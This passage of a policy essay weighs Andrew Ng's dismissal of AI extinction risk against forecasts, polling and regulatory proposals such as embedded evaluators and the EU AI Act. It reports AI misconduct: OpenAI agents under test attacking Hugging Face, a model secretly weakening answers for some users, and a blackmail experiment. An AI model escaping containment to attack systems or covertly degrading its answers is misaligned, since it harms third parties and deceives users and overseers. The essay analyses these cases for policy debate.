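METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. Ng might suspect a sales pitch because Anthropic was about to sell shares, but a company trying to impress investors with runaway AI would be more likely to overstate the acceleration.

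### The forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a good deal. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it couldn't have both. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be superintelligence or something close to it.

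Their biggest reason was METR's report. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
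|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgment about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

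The dates are close together, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the methods extrapolate a recent trend and several rely on data from one company. The full model gives February 2027 only because every run inconsistent with one interpretation of METR's results was discarded, so the date depends on that interpretation being correct.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. *AI 2027* put superintelligence in 2027. At the end of 2025 the group moved it to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, brought his date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. Three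 months later they revised their forecasts again. Forecasters whose dates can shift by six or seven years within a year don't know the date very precisely. But they revise it in both directions as evidence comes in, whereas Ng was still saying "decades" in March after several months of rapid progress.

Other close observers are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030, about when the student who wrote to Ng would graduate. LeCun still agrees with Ng. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that when an interviewer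 in India asked him about superintelligence arriving soon, he answered, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime.

### Work that a computer can't mark

The most serious objection to these forecasts comes from people who expect AI to keep improving quickly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on such tasks and its results on open-ended ones. No program can check whether a research question was worth asking, but a program can check a proof, so a model can attempt one thousands of times and its developers can reward the attempts that work.

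Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers rejected the papers, a verdict the researchers considered unambiguous. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve, which is wise because these first results, from 2026, could be out of date within months.

Patel and Kapoor therefore disagree mainly about what AI research is like. Patel draws his conclusion from what AI has done in fields where answers can be checked, especially mathematics. Much of AI research is like that, since researchers can measure whether a new training method gets a better score from the same number of chips. But someone also has to decide which expensive experiments to run and whether a better score means a better model. If AI stays poor at those decisions, they will limit how much it can speed up the research as a whole. METR's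 finding that AI still mostly assists Anthropic's researchers fits this view, though METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that institutions will set the pace at which AI changes society. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal". The argument is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI companies, which build and test models and use them in their own research without needing much permission. Even these companies need electricity, chips and planning approval for new data centres.

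Better measurements could settle some of this. Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, but credited it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The key figure is how much of a company's progress comes from AI's help, and whether it grows with each new model. If it stays near 1.7 while the models get much better, something that AI can't do is holding research back. If it climbs to 3 and then 5 with no matching growth in computing power, AI's improvements are speeding up further improvements. It would also help to know how many of a lab's important ideas came from AI without a person's direction. More randomised trials like the one METR ran in 2025 would help too, because they measure researchers' speed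 rather than rely on staff to judge their own.

### When it comes, and whether it kills

When superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be are separate questions, and people who expect it soon don't always fear it. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already be here. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he tells Mounk that extinction by AI ranks with the chance that aliens land tomorrow. Altman said in July 2026 that people were now "in the singularity" and that it would be "hugely positive" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, takes the opposite view to Kaplan on both points. He told The Independent that he disagreed with the dates in *AI 2027*, but that if people didn't work out how to make AI safe, it could be the last technology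 humanity ever built. He thought hardly any expert would dispute this, but Ng does.

Leaving aside other ways AI could cause a disaster, the two questions fit together like this:

P(catastrophe by a given year) = P(superintelligence by then) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence)

If superintelligence is far off, the problem is much less urgent but not much smaller. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built, and that the chance of it being built is 5% within ten years and 90% within a century. She should put the risk of catastrophe at 1% for the decade and 18% for the century.

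If Ng is right about the date, Coxon was wrong to talk about the end of the decade, and Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years is far too high. Governments would have little reason to stop AI development in 2026. But the date has no bearing on Coxon and Hubinger's underlying claim that people don't know how to control a superintelligence and could die if they built one.

Extra time could make superintelligence safer, because developers would have more failures to learn from and more years to fix the problems they found. This is the best argument Ng could draw from a distant date. But it holds only if people do the work in the meantime, and they may put it off if everyone tells them the danger is science fiction.

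A distant date also does little to support his estimate of one in 10 million, which covers 100 years from 2023. If AGI arrived in 2065, the estimate would still cover almost 60 more years. Even if the chance of superintelligence in the whole century were only 10%, Ng would have to believe that it had at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone once it existed.

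## Do extinction warnings do harm?

Andrew Ng has argued since October 2023 that extinction warnings do harm even if nothing ever comes of them. He says they discourage students from working in AI and take up time that lawmakers need for more immediate dangers. He also blames them for some of the public's distrust of AI, and expects that distrust to delay useful projects and lead to bad laws.

Some of these effects are harmful only if the warnings are false. If a job in AI really might contribute to human extinction, a student who turned it down for that reason made a sensible choice.

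### Distraction

Ng told the Senate in 2023 that leaders in Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth" for AI, and that talk of catastrophe might distract them from products that were actually risky. An editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint that year. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes the editorial and asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read five headlines with short opening texts, all on one topic: existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of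 the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

If Ng is right, people who read about existential risk should have become less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk, in points on each scale. The first two results in the middle column come from the first experiment and the other two from the second.

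| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports Ng. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

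The experiment is good evidence about ordinary readers, but Ng was talking about legislators. A survey participant can easily rate two dangers highly, but a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result doesn't settle what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

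Extinction warnings do reach some legislators. ControlAI, a campaign group, began briefing British parliamentarians about extinction risk in December 2024. By May 2026 it reported that 125 of them had signed its statement calling for binding regulation, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026). But the signatures don't show what those parliamentarians would have worked on otherwise. A better test would compare how much time committees spent on fraud, bias and privacy before and after extinction became a common topic. These subjects also overlap with extinction risk, since a legislator worried about hackers and one worried about losing control of AI would both want to know about the attack on Hugging Face.

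Another version of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster development that followed made people more worried.

### A message that rarely moves people

In March 2026, Ng cited a British study that he said found warnings about AI-enabled warfare and the environment worked better than warnings about extinction. He didn't name the study, but it was probably a trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. The group's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists warfare among the harms it planned to test warnings about. The trial was meant to help campaigners turn public worry into action.

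*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index that set environmental harm at 100, harm to jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

Ng also wrote that job losses and harm to children motivate people to act, a claim that fits an American study better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 adults in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came somewhere in the middle, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of their own death and struggle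 to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

These results are a problem for Ng as well as for the campaigners. If extinction is the message least likely to make people sign a petition or contact a politician, extinction warnings are a poor explanation for public pressure to restrict AI. Ng could reply that the warnings influence legislators directly, or that they make people uneasy without leading them to act. Neither study tested those possibilities.

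Both studies also came before the Hugging Face attack. In July and August 2026, Engagious tested messages on focus groups of liberal and conservative Americans. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and data centres, then describing the attack, and then turning to future catastrophes. Engagious found that this order worked with men and women of both political leanings. The attack may have given warnings about future catastrophes the concrete example they had lacked.

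### What Americans thought after September

Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience in September 2026, so if frightening talk can quickly turn the public against AI, it should have done so then. In an AP-NORC poll published the next month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same share, 63%, from a February survey, and YouGov (2026) found a higher one, 71%, in May. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so small gaps mean little, but there is no sign of a jump after the warning.

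Other polls also show little change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference.

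Ng is right, though, that many people take the possibility of extinction seriously. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A Politico poll taken in the week after Coxon's post found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). These views are much gloomier than the typical AI researcher's.

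It is less clear that the warnings created this fear. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to the same warnings, so party politics may explain more of the rise than the warnings do. The first large wave of extinction warnings came in 2023, but Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI then improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

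Ng argues in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* that distrust of AI is harmful. He cites an Edelman survey in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, while in China 10% rejected it and 54% embraced it. Americans who rarely used AI cited lack of trust more often than lack of motivation or access. Ng blames this distrust on companies that compare their products to nuclear weapons, and on journalists who reported Anthropic's blackmail experiment without making clear how hard researchers had worked to produce the result.

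He has a good point about the blackmail coverage, but Americans have other reasons for distrust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents harming it. Someone who thinks an AI company will take her job or ignore her safety can distrust that company without believing in a rogue superintelligence.

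### Students and stalled projects

Ng's evidence that extinction warnings deter students from AI careers is anecdotal. He wrote in 2023 that high school students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company backed by his AI Fund, were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause human extinction and didn't want to be part of that. He repeated to the Senate that the warnings were discouraging students from entering the field, but he gave no figures either time.

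Enrolment figures alone wouldn't prove Ng's point, because students have other worries. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% of students in a 2025 survey of five countries feared they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. A fall in applications could reflect that fear, or a bad job market. Researchers would need to find people who had considered a career in AI but chosen something else, and ask them why.

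Warnings can also attract people to the field, as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have done with Coxon. They may discourage some students from building AI but lead others to work on making it safe, which Ng says he wants done.

Ng's example of a useful project stopped by distrust is a data centre that Google planned to build in Indiana until local protests ended the plan. He concedes that communities object to data centres for reasons besides a general dislike of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and lists water, power bills and noise among the complaints. It also notes that the biggest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped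 a data centre. Extinction warnings may make people more willing to object, but they seem to be a minor cause of the opposition at most.

Ng's best example of harm is nuclear power. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he argues that exaggerated fear of it, which he says oil companies encouraged, held back the building of reactors and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. This harm was easy to overlook because nobody could identify a particular person whom a reactor would have saved. It could be just as easy to overlook the harm if a medicine arrived ten years late because governments had slowed AI down. But people can compare deaths from reactors with deaths from coal, and there is no such record for superintelligence. The nuclear example therefore shows that too much caution can kill, but not how much caution is too much for AI.

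### Comparing the two mistakes

Dismissing a real danger can also kill people. Safety research and new laws take years, and governments may not start in time if well-known scientists assure them that nothing is wrong. The evidence that this has happened is no better than Ng's evidence about students. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development, for example, but he cites competition with China as his reason.

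So it makes sense to ask how bad each mistake would be. Suppose governments slow AI development, and a million people die because new treatments arrive later. Suppose the slowdown also removes a tenth of whatever extinction risk there is. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the average number of lives it saves is:

chance of extinction × 1/10 × 8 billion

| Chance of extinction | Lives saved, on average | Lives lost to delay |
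|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million (Ng) | 80 | 1 million |
| One in 800 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 5% | 40 million | 1 million |

With Ng's figure for the probability of extinction, the slowdown leads to 12,500 deaths for every one it prevents, while with a 5% probability it prevents 40 deaths for every one it leads to. The policy, its harms and its benefits are the same in both cases, so the disagreement comes entirely from the probability.

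Even if only a fifth of the researchers' 5% estimate is for extinction, and the rest is for permanent loss of power, the slowdown would still save 8 million lives on average. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would save about 3 million. Someone who considers Hubinger alarmist could therefore favour a slowdown that did this much harm.

The other figures are invented, and Ng could challenge them. If the slowdown removed only a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, then at a 5% chance of extinction it would prevent an expected 400,000 deaths, fewer than it caused. He also told the Senate that AI could greatly speed up the response to a pandemic, so delaying it might increase another danger. This objection is stronger than his estimate of the odds of extinction, because it could persuade people who think extinction is a real possibility.

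Ng's opponents can dispute the number of deaths, since many precautions would cause far fewer than a general slowdown. A precaution that caused 1,000 deaths and removed a tenth of the risk would be worth taking if the chance of extinction were above one in 800,000. At Ng's odds, a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth taking only if it caused fewer than 80 deaths. But a person would have to be extremely confident in his estimate to reject the first precaution because of that difference.

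## What rules does he want, and which risks would they cover?

If extinction is as unlikely as Ng thinks, hardly any precaution against it would be worth taking, so he favours rules aimed at other dangers. He told the Senate in 2023 that governments should make sure medical devices and self-driving cars are safe and that lending software doesn't discriminate. But he opposes regulating the AI models inside such products.

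### Motors, blenders and cars

In that statement Ng compares AI to the electric motor. The motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. Legislators can work out how a car might hurt someone and write rules to prevent it, but they can't do this for motors in general, because motors have too many uses. A trained AI model is also a technology, "essentially a piece of math", until engineers build it into software for a purpose such as medical diagnosis. *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter in Ng's newsletter, counts a website that offers a chat service as an application. Ng would therefore let governments regulate ChatGPT, but not the model behind it.

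He particularly dislikes thresholds based on computing power. President Biden's 2023 order set one at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25, according to Agent Liability EU. Ng thinks they make no more sense than regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Similarly, a small model can give bad medical advice or help control a weapon.

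Such thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Three years after a government set a threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^23, and the rule wouldn't apply. But thresholds have the advantage, which Ng doesn't mention, that they can be applied before training starts, because a company already knows roughly how much computing it will use. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, which matters if the danger could arise during training.

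Aviation, Ng's favourite example of safe engineering, doesn't support the motor comparison. American regulators certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, since a fault in one type of engine can endanger every kind of plane that uses it. Ng could reply that regulators certify engines for flying, not engines in general. Still, thousands of companies build products on the same few frontier models, and most of them couldn't find or repair a fault in the model. A law covering only finished products would hold all of them responsible for a fault that only the model's developer could correct.

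### What he would regulate

Ng wants stricter rules for riskier applications, and he judges risk partly by what the product does and partly by how many people it reaches. A chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100 users. Larger companies can also handle more paperwork, and he notes that this is why the American workplace safety agency puts heavier duties on large employers than on small ones.

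He would also make the largest platforms more transparent. A bill before Congress at the time would have opened social media companies to more outside scrutiny, and Ng wanted to extend it to any company that delivers content to a large audience. His example was YouTube, which for years tuned its recommendations to keep people watching. This promoted hateful videos, and even YouTube's employees were mostly unaware of it. He suspected that AI products had similar hidden problems, such as simulated girlfriends and boyfriends that manipulate lonely users for profit.

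He asked for public money for the Department of Energy and the standards institute to study AI risks. He pointed out that these agencies would need to pay well because AI engineers are expensive.

Ng's view on liability has to be pieced together from separate remarks. He opposes "unreasonable types of liability on model trainers" when somebody else misuses their models. In New Delhi, he also opposed letting companies blame their own AI agents for what the agents do. So responsibility would fall on whoever used the model, which would be the developer only when it used the model itself.

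These are sensible rules for biased lending software or a dangerous medical device. They are much less suited to loss of control, because the number of people a model reaches is a poor guide to that danger. A model that only a company's own staff can use reaches few people, but it could be the most capable in the world and be writing the code for its successor. Under Ng's tiers, it would get the least scrutiny at the stage that worries his opponents most.

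### The order of June 2026

Ng has accepted one government measure that deals with AI models themselves, the executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), imposes duties on government agencies but none on AI companies.

The agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and coordinate repairs. They had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that none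 of this authorises a compulsory licence. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), a letter published that week, Ng called the order "a close call" but "a reasonable compromise". Anthropic's Mythos model had become much better at finding flaws in code, and he accepted this as "a legitimate risk". He expects such models to favour defenders eventually, since people can fix the flaws the models find. In the meantime, a well-funded attacker such as a foreign government might find flaws in systems whose owners can't afford to look for them. He therefore thought it reasonable for companies to share their models with the government voluntarily.

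The order avoids his objection to computing thresholds because it measures what a model can do. But it applies to a model before release, regardless of the product it ends up in, and a model at that stage is technology by his definition. Ng can approve of the order without contradicting himself because participation is voluntary. Still, he has accepted that a model can be dangerous enough to justify testing in its own right, which is hard to reconcile with treating it like a motor.

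He also warned against going further, using the example of professional hair braiders. Many American states make them train for hundreds of hours to get a licence, although the worst they are likely to do is give a client lice or an infection. Ng would rather have no regulation of braiding than this much, and he thinks the same will often be true of AI. The comparison relies on the harm being small and treatable, as everyone agrees it is for braiding, so it can't persuade someone who thinks an AI accident could do large and irreversible harm.

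The order's test covers only hacking. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the government already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for biological and chemical dangers too. But officials learn little from testing shortly before release about what a company has been doing with the model in the preceding months.

### Amodei's alternative

The first step in Amodei's September 2026 plan is for each frontier developer to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would have desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them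 to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Amodei thinks they would need government help with this, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. He suggests starting with narrow aims, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He doesn't expect a complete worldwide pause, since it would be extremely hard to check that everyone had stopped.

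Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also stop AI from improving itself without limit and slow progress at the frontier more generally. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

This plan covers the danger that Ng's rules leave out, but each step is harder to achieve than the one before. Alberto reports that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China has some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips it can buy. Amodei thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later, but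 that lead might equally convince China that the limits are meant to keep it behind.

Dave Karpf agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the rules. The same objection applies to embedded evaluators as long as companies can choose them and decide what they may publish. For example, Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from the November report on its research. A law could fix this by giving evaluators the right to stay and to report to a regulator, as bank supervisors do.

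The White House has taken a softer version of Amodei's first step. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the companies are to monitor their models during training and after release, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and both report to an independent board committee. But the government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method.

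### What European law covers

In 2023 Ng praised how the EU's draft AI Act dealt with applications such as software that sorts job applicants, but objected to "onerous reporting requirements" for companies that train general-purpose models. The final Act regulates both applications and models.

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, describes the "systemic risks" that general-purpose models could pose. Constantin points out that it lists cyberattacks, which Ng takes seriously, alongside loss of control, which he doesn't. Loss of control includes difficulty keeping a model aligned with human intentions. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

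Constantin goes too far in concluding that Europe "settled the argument in law" before it broke out in September. A recital explains why legislators passed a law but imposes no duties by itself, and legislators can be wrong about what is dangerous. In addition, the worst outcome recital 110 describes is a chain reaction affecting "an entire city" or community. The recital's list of risks isn't exhaustive, but someone could accept every risk on it and still agree with Ng about extinction.

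The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, disclose certain information and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it against deliberate attacks, track serious incidents and protect it from theft or tampering, according to Harbor Legal. Computing power is one way to identify such models. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives two broader criteria: abilities that match those of the most advanced models, or a large effect on the European market through the model's reach. The second criterion is close to the test Ng proposed to the Senate.

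Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It may lack the staff to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

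The EU has postponed the part of the Act that Ng liked, the duties for high-risk applications. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The rules for models, which he opposed, stayed in force.

### Who would have covered the Hugging Face test?

In his Senate statement, Ng describes a system that sits in a company's data centre, "subject to testing and experimentation", with no outside users. He classes such a system as technology, not an application. OpenAI's agents were undergoing this kind of test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so his distinction would have exempted them from regulation.

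The other regimes would not all have done better:

| Regime | Status in July 2026 | Would it have covered the test? |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary framework due by 1 August | Only if OpenAI had volunteered, and mainly just before a release |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force, enforcement powers due on 2 August | Unclear for models not yet on the market |
| Amodei's evaluators | Not yet proposed | Yes, if OpenAI had let them in |
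| White House accord | Not yet signed | Yes, for companies that sign and keep to it |

The European answer is unclear because the Act seems inconsistent about models that are not yet on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* describes systemic risks as arising throughout a model's life, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* calls for testing before a model first goes on the market. But the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission would have had a stronger case if OpenAI was already selling one of the models in Europe.

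Compulsory testing might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, which the June order and the European rules encourage developers to do. A law that requires dangerous tests also needs to require a safe place to run them. Embedded evaluators might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment wasn't safe, though the company's own staff had failed to act on a warning in May.

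Ng's best reply is that existing law already covers what happened. If a manufacturer tests a motor and it flies off the bench into a neighbour's house, the manufacturer has to pay for the damage, even if it hasn't sold any motors. That doesn't require a special law on motors. Hugging Face could likewise sue OpenAI for negligence, citing the missing safeguards and the warning in May. California's lawsuit may show how far existing law reaches.

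Criminal law fits less well. The main American anti-hacking statute, which the June order directs prosecutors to enforce, mostly punishes people who break into a computer knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI hadn't told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a court can't jail the agents. Prosecutors could use the statute against someone who sends an agent to steal data, but it works poorly against a company that failed to contain one.

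Civil liability fits better, but a company can't lose more than it has, which also weakened Zuckerberg's argument for relying on liability. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $1 trillion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would justify only about a tenth of the precautions the danger called for. Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest.

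Ng could also fix his distinction between models and applications by counting a model as an application as soon as a company connects it to tools or the internet, even if only its own staff use it. This would keep his principle that governments should regulate what people do with AI, and it would have covered the Hugging Face test. It would also cover much of the work that Amodei wants evaluators to watch, since developers routinely train and test agents with tools. Ng and Amodei would then be arguing about how strict the checks should be, which is easier to settle than whether a model is like a motor.

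### Models that anyone can download

Ng resists regulating models largely because he wants to protect open-weight ones, whose developers could be sued over what strangers do with them. He usually calls these models open source, though a developer can publish a model's weights without its training data.

Ng argues that open models keep markets competitive and make AI safer. He told the Senate that some of the most secure software is open source, because anyone can look for flaws and developers fix them quickly. His *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) adds that nobody can take an open model away from its users. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 with limits on using it to build competing models, and at first it secretly weakened the answers it gave to people doing such work. The US government then required a licence before any foreigner could use the model, including Anthropic's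 own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide. Businesses and allied governments learned that they could almost overnight lose a tool they relied on.

The attack on Hugging Face supplied another argument for open models, which is that defenders may need abilities that a cautious developer blocks. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but the model's safeguards didn't recognise the work as defensive. It then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack quickly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

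The main objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Fable 5 episode, which Ng cites as an abuse of power, also shows what a developer can do with a closed model that turns out to be dangerous. With an open model, the developer can publish a safer version, but criminals will keep the old one. Open-source software is different in this respect, because people install security patches to protect themselves, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. Models are also harder to inspect. Programmers can read source code, but even specialists can only partly interpret the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

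Amodei makes a similar case without calling for a ban on open models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that in July 2026 he denied ever having advocated one. He said developers find it hard to put safeguards on open models or monitor their use, and he wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models before release.

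Ng's side can point out that people have raised this alarm too early before. Yann LeCun recalled in September that Amodei thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish in 2019, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). GPT-2 now looks harmless. But OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, published the full model within the year, so its mistake delayed public access by a few months. Releasing a dangerous open model could not be undone, which makes testing before release more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

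Such tests needn't burden the small developers Ng wants to protect. A government could use a cheap first test of dangerous abilities, like the one in the June order, and require a full examination only of the few models that scored high on it. This requirement wouldn't bind developers abroad, however. Gardels reports in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that Ng worries China is already winning over the world with open models while America mostly sells closed ones. If American rules delayed American open models but not Chinese ones, users would switch to models that the American government had never tested.
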